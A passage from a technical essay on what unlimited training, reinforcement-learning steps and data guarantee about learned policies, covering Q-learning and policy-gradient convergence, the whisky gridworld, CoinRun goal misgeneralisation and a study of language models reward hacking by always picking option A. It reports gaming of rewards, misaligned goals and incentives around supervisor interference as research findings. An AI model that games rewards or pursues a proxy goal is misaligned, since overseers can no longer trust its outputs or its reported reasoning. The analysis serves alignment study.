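where λ measures its complexity and the lower cost wins. Suppose the aligned solution's loss is lower by 0.01 but its λ is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, its advantage in loss is worth 10 and its extra complexity costs about 69, so the misaligned solution wins easily. With 10,000 examples the figures are 100 and 92, and the aligned solution just wins. If the two losses are exactly equal, the simpler solution wins at every n, and by a growing amount.

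Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions it favours change during training as they would in Bayesian inference if the number of training examples, n, were rising. If they are right, longer training can correct a bias towards a simple solution only where that solution fits the training data worse than the alternative. A simpler, misaligned policy that matches the aligned one on every training example would still be favoured however long training continued.

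Someone could still argue that endless training favours a network that pursues the objective, because one general mechanism for working out what scores well might be more efficient than thousands of separate habits. Circuit efficiency is a possible reason training would favour such a network. The argument would need evidence that the general mechanism is more efficient for the dataset in question, since even in modular addition this depends on the number of examples. Varma and colleagues also caution that efficiency is harder to define in realistic networks, where many circuits each contribute part of the answer and none achieves perfect training accuracy by itself.

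## Unlimited steps of reinforcement learning in a fixed environment

In reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed dataset, the agent's actions determine what data it gets, so an endless run might cover every situation or repeat the same few moves forever. The field's best-known convergence theorem assumes that the run covers every situation. It applies to Q-learning, an algorithm that learns how much return to expect from each action.

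### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state s and an action a. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm updates that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here α is the step size, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The term in brackets is a new estimate, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-valued action b in the new state. The update moves the old entry part of the way towards this estimate.

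Suppose the agent that can find food by staying on the sand starts with all entries at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time it stays on the sand and gets a reward of 1, the entry for staying there rises to 0.5. If it later moves from hard ground to the sand, it gets no reward, but the entry for moving rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the food in this way, and in the limit the two entries reach 10 and about 8.8, the returns of the best policy from each state.

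Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1, in an environment with finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities, if:

- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often
- for each state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number
- the rewards are bounded

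Once the entries are close enough to their correct values, always taking the action with the highest entry (the "greedy" policy) is optimal. Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong, and some published ones contain serious errors. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, therefore wrote a version of this proof that a computer could check. It covers an agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule while it learns.

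### What the conditions do

Bounded rewards keep the estimates, and the noise in them, within limits.

The step-size condition requires steps large enough in total to overcome the starting value, but shrinking fast enough to average out noise. Suppose the last move of an episode pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its correct entry is 5. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the entry is the average of the payments so far, and it converges to 5. The sum of these steps is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite (about 1.64), as the condition requires. A constant step size of 0.1 breaks the condition on the squares, and the entry keeps fluctuating around 5 forever, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, because their sum is finite. The starting value keeps a weight of 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one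 half, so an entry that started at 100 would never fall below 50, however many updates it received.

Watkins and Dayan call the infinite visits the most important condition. The algorithm changes an entry only when the agent tries that action in that state, and a finite number of tries may give an unrepresentative sample. They add that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under weaker conditions when the environment involves chance.

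The proof also relies on storing the values in a table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, so the theorem doesn't apply to Q-learning with a neural network.

Even where the theorem applies, it describes the greedy policy, not what the agent does during training. Chang and Bansal (2026) prove a similar theorem for agents that have to reach a target in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. They point out that an agent that takes a random action with some fixed probability always falls short of the optimum, even though its table converges.

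Their experiments also show that such a theorem implies little about how long learning takes. On a problem whose target was 76 steps from the start, the plain version of their algorithm still had the largest possible error in the starting state's value after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the target. Information about the target moved back one state per episode, and each entry averaged it with all the old, wrong estimates. The same guarantee covers a version that made the same updates in reverse order, from the end of each episode to its start, and that version had no error after 215 samples.

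### One irreversible action

Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to no reward. The agent can never return to try the other door, so the entry for that door keeps its starting value forever. The theorem requires infinitely many tries of each door, but the agent gets only one try in total, whatever its exploration schedule or step size.

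Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action might lead to paradise or to irreversible disaster, so the agent takes an unacceptable risk whether it ignores the action or tries it.

Episodes solve the problem if each one ends by returning the agent to the room, since the agent can then try both doors without limit. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows this because it doesn't require each experience to begin where the last one ended.

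Without resets, even small risks break the condition. If every step has at least probability ε of an irreversible mistake, the chance of avoiding one for t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. The agent could reduce its exploration fast enough to have some chance of never making such a mistake, but then it would never try the dangerous action in at least some runs, so the condition would still fail.

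Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured this kind of trapping with a simulated robot arm that moved objects around a table. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as they moved the targets closer to the table's edge. With a reset after each episode, the share stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero without resets when they added a shelf below the edge that caught fallen objects within the arm's reach, although objects left the table just as often. The experiment isolates irreversibility as the cause of the trapping, but it doesn't test the Q-learning theorem itself, because the arm learned with a neural network and a policy-gradient method.

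Unlike in a simulator, actions in the real world often can't be undone. Turner remarks that an agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Under their assumptions, the agent asks for help ever more rarely, and its average reward approaches the mentor's, which may be lower than optimal.

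An agent can also fail to explore when all its actions are reversible. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied how readily language-model agents switch to a different action after a failure. When switching was made rare in a model's initial training text, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. The training could reward only the actions that the agent took. Longer training would not obviously help, since each round makes the agent less likely to try switching and be rewarded for it.

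### Two algorithms, two limits

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the same kind of table. It differs in one term of the update. Where Q-learning uses the value of the best-looking next action, Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Sarsa therefore learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its random exploration. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that Sarsa converges to the same optimal values as Q-learning if exploration fades to nothing, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent can do this by exploring with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1.

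If exploration continues at a fixed rate, Q-learning and Sarsa can end up with different policies. In a three-state example from the same paper, going right from one state leads to a place where a wrong move loses a lot of reward. For an agent that never explores, right is worth 75.8 and left 74.9. For an agent that takes exploratory actions half the time, right is worth 58.6 and left 58.8. After unlimited training, Q-learning favours right, which is the best policy if the agent will stop exploring, while Sarsa favours left, which is the best policy if it will keep exploring at that rate.

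### When the environment changes the action

Exploration, a damaged motor, a safety constraint, and errors from compressing a policy to fit on small hardware can all stop an agent from taking the action its learned policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study these cases with one extension of the Markov decision process. The agent has a policy π, which they call the virtual policy. In state s, the environment carries out action a with probability P_A(a | π, s), which may depend on the whole policy. The resulting behaviour is the empirical policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s) is π(a | s), so the virtual and empirical policies are the same.

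They then compare four objectives that a reinforcement-learning algorithm might satisfy in the limit:

- **Reward maximisation:** π has the highest expected return when the environment selects actions according to P_A.
- **Bellman optimality:** Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)], and π takes the action with the highest Q.
- **Virtual policy value:** Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, b)], with b drawn from π, and π takes the action with the highest Q.
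- **Empirical policy value:** the same equation, but with b drawn from P_A, and π again takes the action with the highest Q.

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. E is the expectation over the next state s′ and, in the policy-value equations, also over b.

In an ordinary decision process, all four objectives lead to optimal policies. The Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution, and taking the highest-valued action under that solution earns the highest possible return. The two policy-value objectives become identical, because π and P_A give the same next action. A policy that satisfies them always takes the best action according to its own value function, and the policy improvement theorem implies that such a policy is optimal.

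When the environment changes actions, the objectives can have different solutions. P_A doesn't appear in Bellman optimality or virtual policy value, so their solutions are the policies that would be optimal if the environment carried out every choice. Reward maximisation takes every modification into account. Under empirical policy value, the optimal policy accounts for changes to later actions but chooses the current action as though the environment were certain to carry it out.

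Empirical policy value may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one decision and three actions, where the environment replaces action 3 with the worst action only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. Action 3 looks best unless the policy is certain to choose it, in which case it looks worse than action 1. No policy is best by its own values, so their theorem for this objective, which assumes a solution exists, does not guarantee convergence here.

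### The whisky experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small world in which an agent can damage its own later behaviour. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching some gold. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but from then on 90% of its actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. In the paper's test with neural networks, a version of Q-learning drank the whisky, while an otherwise similar version of Sarsa learned to avoid it.

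Suppose that walking around the flask leads to a return of 44. After drinking, an agent that walked straight to the gold would get a return of 45, but one that staggers gets only 20. (These figures are invented and include discounting.) Q-learning values the whisky at 5 + 45 = 50, because its update assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. An algorithm that uses the actions the agent actually takes values it at 5 + 20 = 25. Q-learning therefore learns to drink, and the other algorithm learns to walk around.

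Q-learning has plenty of evidence here, since the table has separate entries for drunk and sober states and the agent experiences many drunken walks. But when the agent chooses to go right and stumbles left, the algorithm updates the entry for going left. So the entry for going right while drunk stays high, which is correct because a step to the right does bring the agent closer to the gold.

Langlois and Everitt ran a smaller version, on a grid four squares wide and two high, with four algorithms. Q-learning is designed to reach Bellman optimality. They split Sarsa into two versions. In its update, Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment carried out. The fourth algorithm was an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and moves towards those with higher returns. It comes closest to direct reward maximisation,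 although it can get stuck in a local optimum. They biased the random moves away from the gold so that drunkenness would be a disadvantage even on such a small grid.

After 10⁸ training steps, in 15 runs per algorithm, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa had learned to drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy had learned to avoid it. The difference came from which next action the update used. Leike's team had suggested that it lay between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about a policy other than the one the agent follows, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, but Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and still learned to drink.

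The same difference matters for human oversight, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions has no incentive to stop a supervisor from changing them.

### Convergence without maximum reward

More training would not stop a Q-learning agent from drinking the whisky. Langlois and Everitt proved that if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, Q-learning's table converges to the optimal values of the decision process without modifications. The agent therefore follows the policy that would be best if whisky had no effect on its movements, even though it does.

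Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it updated the entry for the action that the agent chose, because stumbling would then count as part of how the environment responds. One could therefore say that the designers recorded the wrong action, and Langlois and Everitt agree. But this means that the same algorithm, in the same world, can reach opposite limits depending on which action the designers record. This fix also fails for some modifications that depend on more of the policy than its choice in the current state.

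A one-state problem in their appendix shows further differences between the algorithms. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The best policy therefore puts most of its probability on the action with the worst reward. They ran each algorithm 100 times and also included REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Final expected reward in the one-state problem |
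|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | No | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | Not tested | −0.54 |

Choosing at random would have earned 0, so four of the five algorithms learned to do worse than chance. Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky but failed here because it ignores changes to the current action, and this problem has no later steps. REINFORCE did worst. Its update rule gives the correct gradient only if the policy's own probabilities generate the actions, so even its convergence to a local optimum depends on that assumption.

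Langlois and Everitt conclude that many reinforcement-learning algorithms "systematically deviate from reward maximization" when the environment changes their actions. "Run to convergence" means that the algorithm has run until its policy stops changing. That policy maximises reward if the algorithm's assumptions about the environment are true and its search has succeeded. The convergence theorem guarantees both for Q-learning that uses a table, explores fully and has every action carried out as chosen. Anyone making an argument about a future system that learns in some other way, or that can break its own motors, needs a separate reason to think that training converges to the policy with the most reward.

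## Global optima, local optima and the time it takes to reach them

Q-learning with a table finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train language models, adjust the policy directly, in the direction that increases expected return. They might stop at a local optimum or take too long to reach the global one.

Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on which small changes its parameters allow, so the same behaviour can be a local optimum for one policy class and not for another.

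Suppose a robot can walk, jog or run. Walking earns 5, jogging makes it fall over and earns 0, and running earns 10. If its policy stores a separate probability for each gait, "always walk" is not a local optimum, because moving 1% of the probability from walking to running raises the expected reward from 5 to 5.05. Now suppose the policy has a single parameter x between 0 and 1, and walks, jogs and runs with probabilities (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x². The expected reward is

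5(1 − x)² + 10x²

which is 5 at x = 0, falls to 3.33 at x = 1/3, and then climbs to 10 at x = 1. Gradient ascent from any x below 1/3 ends at "always walk". The robot and the rewards are the same, but this policy can't shift probability from walking to running without also jogging more.

### Why a table reaches the global optimum

The policy table that theorists usually study has one logit for each action in each state, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The exact gradient, averaged over all the chance involved, changes each logit in proportion to

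d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in that state. The advantage A(s, a) is how much higher the expected return is if the agent takes a in s than if it samples an action from its policy.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on this table converges to the best possible return from every state. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a small enough learning rate, and training episodes that have some chance of starting in each state. The result isn't obvious, because the objective can have a complicated shape and the factor π(a | s) makes the gradient almost vanish near every deterministic policy, including bad ones.

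A single decision between actions with rewards of 10, 1 and 0 illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose training stalled with the agent almost always taking the action with reward 1. With small steps the average reward never falls, so it would have to approach 1 from below. The best action's reward would always be above average, so its logit would keep rising, while the worst action's logit would eventually only fall. Once the worst action is less than nine times as probable as the best one, the average reward is above 1, which contradicts the assumption that it stalled at 1. The harder part is showing that the ratio of the two probabilities falls that far. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) uses the same kind of contradiction for a related method, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs, weighted by reward.

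The condition on starting states matters because an agent gets no gradient for a state it never visits. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states where every episode starts at one end, the only reward is at the other end, and one of four actions moves the agent forward. The policy in this example stores action probabilities directly instead of using softmax. If the chain has about 1,000 states and the policy picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the return is at least 125 below the best possible. A computer would probably round such a gradient to zero. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether softmax gradient ascent always reaches the global optimum when some states are never starting states.

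### How slow it can be

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate. For one decision among K actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and equal starting probabilities, the expected reward after t updates is at most 5K²/t below the best. With ten actions, 50,000 updates are enough to get within 0.01. From other starting points the shortfall still shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the constant can be enormous, because the only general lower bound on the size of the gradient is

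size of gradient ≥ (probability of the best action) × (shortfall in reward)

If the best action is very improbable, the policy can be far from optimal on almost flat ground.

Small differences in starting probabilities can then greatly change how long training takes. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is about 0.15, so both good actions have large advantages, but the 0.9 action is five times as probable as the best one, and its logit at first grows over four times as fast. The policy therefore moves toward the 0.9 action first and later has to move away from it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that this escape takes more than 7,000 updates. If the two good actions swap starting probabilities, the policy moves almost directly to the best one.

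With many states, delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built environments with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The gradients are exact, every action starts out equally probable and every state is an equally likely starting point, so neither poor coverage nor a bad initial policy explains the delay.

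The environments are chains in which the policy can learn the right action in a state only after it has learned the right actions in states further along. The time needed to learn the right action in each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the main state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one main state takes 1,000 updates, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues designed these environments as worst cases, so they don't show that typical problems take this long. But they do rule out any general guarantee that training will converge to the global optimum in a reasonable time.

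### A rare action that pays more

The simplest slow case has one decision and two actions. The common action pays 1, and the rare one pays 10 and starts with probability p₀. When the rare action has probability p, the average reward is 1 + 9p, so its advantage is 9(1 − p) and the common action's is −9p. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives the rates at which the logits change:

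- rare action: 9p(1 − p)
- common action: −9p(1 − p)

The gap between the logits therefore grows at the rate 18p(1 − p). Under softmax, p changes at p(1 − p) times that rate, so

dp/dt = 18p²(1 − p)²

For small p this is close to 18p², and the time needed to reach p = 1/2 is about 1/(18p₀). That is roughly 56,000 time units for p₀ = 10⁻⁶ and 5.6 × 10¹⁰ for p₀ = 10⁻¹², where one update with learning rate η covers η time units. Halfway through that time, p has only doubled, and after 90% of it, p is only ten times p₀. Someone watching the reward curve would see a flat line and might reasonably conclude that training had converged.

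Starting probabilities this small are plausible if the "action" is a whole sequence of moves. A particular sequence of 20 choices between two equally likely options has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and one of 40 has a probability of about 10⁻¹².

Exact gradients also make learning look unrealistically fast, because they use the reward of the rare action before the agent has ever tried it. If the policy stays fixed, an agent needs on average 1/p₀ tries to take the rare action for the first time, which is a million for p₀ = 10⁻⁶ and a trillion for p₀ = 10⁻¹². With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, a learning rate of 1 and one try per update, the exact-gradient calculation predicts that the agent will choose the rare action half the time after 56,000 updates. By then, a real agent would have only about a 5% chance of having tried it at least once.

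### REINFORCE with sampled actions

REINFORCE uses only the rewards of actions that the agent actually takes. In its simplest form, the gap between the logits moves against the rare action by 2ηp each time the agent takes the common action and gets 1, and towards it by about 20η each time the agent takes the rare action and gets 10. The average movement is about 18ηp, as in the exact calculation, but it comes from many small movements against the rare action and very occasional large ones towards it.

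Until the first gain, the rare action becomes rarer. After n common actions its probability is about

p_n = 1/(1/p₀ + 2ηn)

Since this falls only in proportion to 1/n, adding up p_n over all n gives infinity, and the agent is certain to try the rare action eventually. The average wait depends on the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and p₀ = 10⁻⁶ it is about 1.25 million tries. With η at 0.5 or above it is infinite, although the agent still tries the action eventually with probability 1. (Very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite.)

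*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proved that in one-decision problems REINFORCE converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant learning rate. The proof assumes a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action, bounded rewards, and no two actions with the same average reward. It first shows that the agent can't settle on one action and never try another, because each update that favours an action includes a factor of one minus that action's probability, so the policy commits more slowly as it becomes more certain. This step shows only that at least two actions recur forever, and a separate argument rules out both being bad.

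*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) extended this to finite-horizon Markov decision processes, in which every episode ends after a fixed number of steps. It proved that REINFORCE converges to a globally optimal policy at any constant learning rate and samples every action infinitely often, with no added exploration. The proof also doesn't need the assumption about equal average rewards, which would rarely hold in problems with several steps.

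This is much stronger than the older guarantee of a local optimum with a falling learning rate, but the setting is still restrictive. The agent gets endless new episodes, so no mistake is permanent. With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the policy has to be learned separately for each time step, as *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) explains. The theorem also guarantees convergence without limiting how long it takes, and the two-action example shows that it can take very long.

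It also doesn't carry over to every policy-gradient method. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient is far faster. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. In the two-action example, it would need only about 1.5 time units from p₀ = 10⁻⁶. But *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains that with sampled actions, the method can settle permanently on a bad action. Each time the agent samples the common action, the update shrinks the rare action's probability by a constant factor, so the sum of the rare action's probabilities over all updates is finite. With η = 0.1 and the same p₀, the chance that the agent ever tries the rare action is about one in 100,000. Subtracting the policy's average reward from each sampled reward, together with a suitable learning rate,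 restores the guarantee.

### Neural networks

The proofs for tables depend on changing each logit independently. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that improves the policy in one state can worsen it in another. This makes local optima like the robot's "always walk" possible. For policy classes that may not contain the best possible policy, Agarwal and colleagues say the most one can hope for is to match the best policy in the class.

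Mei and Osband give an example with one shared parameter. Two situations are equally likely. Acting pays 10 in the first and −100 in the second, while doing nothing pays 0 in both. A tabular policy would learn to act only in the first situation and earn 5 on average. A policy that must act with the same probability p in both does best by never acting, and earns 0. Ordinary policy gradient finds that optimum. Their method misses it, and gives less weight to updates from surprising actions that turn out worse than average. In the version that ignores such updates completely, training settles at p = 1/11, for an average reward of about −4. Yet they proved that the same method converges to the global optimum for tabular policies, and it escaped the bad start in the three-action example much faster than ordinary policy gradient.

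They also tested how a bad start affects a network that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained it to give the same wrong answer for every image, for between one and 10,000 steps, and then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With REINFORCE, longer bad training led to a higher final error, while with their method the final error hardly changed. The REINFORCE runs might have recovered with more time, so this is evidence of slow escape and not necessarily of local optima.

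### Exploration bonuses change the objective

Developers often add a bonus that rewards a policy for staying random or visiting unusual states, so training maximises a different objective from the original return. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) proposes two tests for the new objective. It is ε-coherent if the policy that maximises it earns a return within ε of the best. It is pseudoconcave if its maximum is the only point where the gradient is zero, so that gradient ascent can't get stuck elsewhere. The two goals conflict because an objective that has exactly the right maximum in every environment must equal the original return, and then it keeps all the same local optima.

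They illustrate this with a car that starts on the higher floor of a valley and gets more reward on a lower floor beyond a hill. The policy has two parameters, which set how strongly it steers towards the target and how much noise it adds. Without a bonus there was a local optimum, and small bonuses did not remove it. Large bonuses removed it but moved the maximum to a policy with a noticeably lower return. A medium-sized bonus for spreading out over positions removed the local optimum, and the policy at the maximum still had a return within 1 of the best.

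The type of bonus also matters. An entropy bonus adds the average of −log π(a) to the reward. Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that with this bonus and exact gradients, the policy converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that keeps some probability on worse actions. Agarwal and colleagues instead used a log barrier, which for two actions adds (λ/2)(log p + log(1 − p)) to the objective and so penalises tiny probabilities much more severely. In the two-action example with exact gradients, the two have very different effects:

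| Added term | Time to p = 1/2 from 10⁻⁶ | Time to p = 1/2 from 10⁻¹² | Final average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 1 | 23,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.999 |
| Log barrier, λ = 0.1 | 90 | 220 | 9.95 |

The entropy bonus barely helps because its gradient is also multiplied by p. The barrier raises the rare action's logit at a rate of about λ/2 however small p is, even before the agent has tried the action, but the trained policy then takes the worse action about 0.6% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, with the barrier, the number of updates grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the starting states used in training cover the state space well. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* also relied on a log barrier for its earlier global guarantee for REINFORCE.

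So if developers use a bonus, "the policy that training converges to" is at best the optimum of reward plus bonus. Anyone who assumes that training maximizes reward has to account for the difference between that optimum and the optimum of reward alone, or assume that the developers remove the bonus later.

### Does the argument need the global optimum?

Some arguments about unlimited training assume only steady improvement from wherever training starts. One example is the prediction that an agent in a maze will take shorter routes as training continues. The agent already takes a shorter route occasionally and earns more when it does, so the prediction doesn't depend on which optimum training eventually reaches. It does require small enough updates and reasonably accurate gradients, since expected return can fall during training when the learning rate is large.

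Suppose the prediction is that the agent will find a hidden passage that opens only after 40 exact moves. If shorter parts of the sequence earn nothing, steady improvement won't lead the agent there, so the prediction depends on training reaching the global optimum. It also requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to try the sequence when training starts. An agent that chooses randomly between two moves at each step would need about a trillion attempts on average to open the passage once. If earlier training led the agent to try the sequence about once in a thousand attempts, it would need about a thousand.

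## Unlimited data and unlimited variety of environments

Unlike extra training steps, extra data can teach an agent about situations its training hasn't covered, but only if the process that generates the data produces those situations.

For a fixed network of the usual kind, unlimited data makes the empirical optimum as good as the population optimum, the model f that minimises

L(f) = Σ p(x) × loss(f, x)

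Here the sum runs over all possible situations x, and p(x) is the probability that x appears in training. The support is the set of situations where p(x) is above zero. A network flexible enough to treat each situation separately minimises L only if it responds as well as possible everywhere on the support, even where p(x) is one in a billion. Outside the support, the model's behaviour doesn't affect L because p(x) is zero. Infinite data therefore determines an optimal model's response only in situations that are on the support and have a single best response.

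### The chance of missing the difference

Suppose two goals require different actions in a fraction q of training situations and the same actions in the rest. The chance that n independent samples include no situation where the actions differ is (1 − q)^n.

| Share q | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 90% | 37% |
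| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Enough data will include a distinguishing case unless q is zero. The formula also assumes independent samples, but an agent's successive observations are far from independent, so a thousand frames from one maze are closer to one independent sample than to a thousand.

### Many levels, one position for the coin

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the right-hand end had plenty of data. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts and dangers. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so q was zero for "get the coin" and "go right". q would still have been zero with infinitely many levels from the same generator.

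They then trained a series of agents with the coin moved to a random place in some of the levels, up to 20% of them. Moving it in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agents missed a moved coin and ran to the end. Moving it in more levels reduced this further. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would still bump into some coins by accident. Even the agents trained with no moved coins missed less often than that, so they had not learned to ignore the coin completely. The researchers conclude that varied levels are not enough and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

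In another of their games, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze during training. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the mouse still used the corner as a guide, even though this sometimes led it to the wrong square. It stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large. A distinguishing case can therefore be present in training without having much effect.

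### When distinguishing cases are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare cases may not be enough. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the two goals disagree in a fraction q of levels, and q is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in levels where the goals agree and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most q.

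This is true however much data there is. With infinite data and q at 1 in 10,000, an exactly optimal policy pursues the right goal in every training level, but a policy within 0.001 of optimal might not. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, because it doesn't assume anything about which acceptable policies training tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They built three small maze games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues and varied q from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until q reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this, and training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

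They also tested training on levels chosen by an automated adversary instead of levels sampled at fixed rates. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its expected return and the best possible return there, and the adversary searches for levels where the current policy's regret is high. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary makes those levels common in training even if they were rare before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any distribution over the same levels.

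In the experiments, the most flexible adversary prevented the failure at every positive q tested when it had the exact best return for each level. When it had to estimate the best return, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. At q = 0, it worked only if it could edit levels in ways that created distinguishing cases. The method thus makes better use of a wide set of possible levels, but someone must first provide those levels and a correct reward for them.

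### Behaviour outside the support

An agent's choices outside the support can still be consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some agents had one goal object, and others had one followed by another. Each maze contained a single object, so the agents were never rewarded for choosing one object over another. They then offered the agents 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times each.

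They gave each object one score per agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would pick more often in pairs they had set aside. About 90% of these predictions were right. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents that had trained on two goals often still valued features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore train on the same kinds of maze in the same amounts and still behave differently outside them. Predicting those differences requires facts about the network and the training history that the population optimum doesn't include.

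### A multiple-choice version of CoinRun

Language models can show the same failure. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on them. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A.

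A Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on the all-A version got 31% of new questions right when the answers were shuffled, and it chose A 94% of the time. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 82% right. Some models wrote out reasoning that reached the correct number but then chose A. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a simple check for the correct number found this on 19% of the test questions, while another language model used as a judge found it on 66%. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model was bigger than several models that were less affected.

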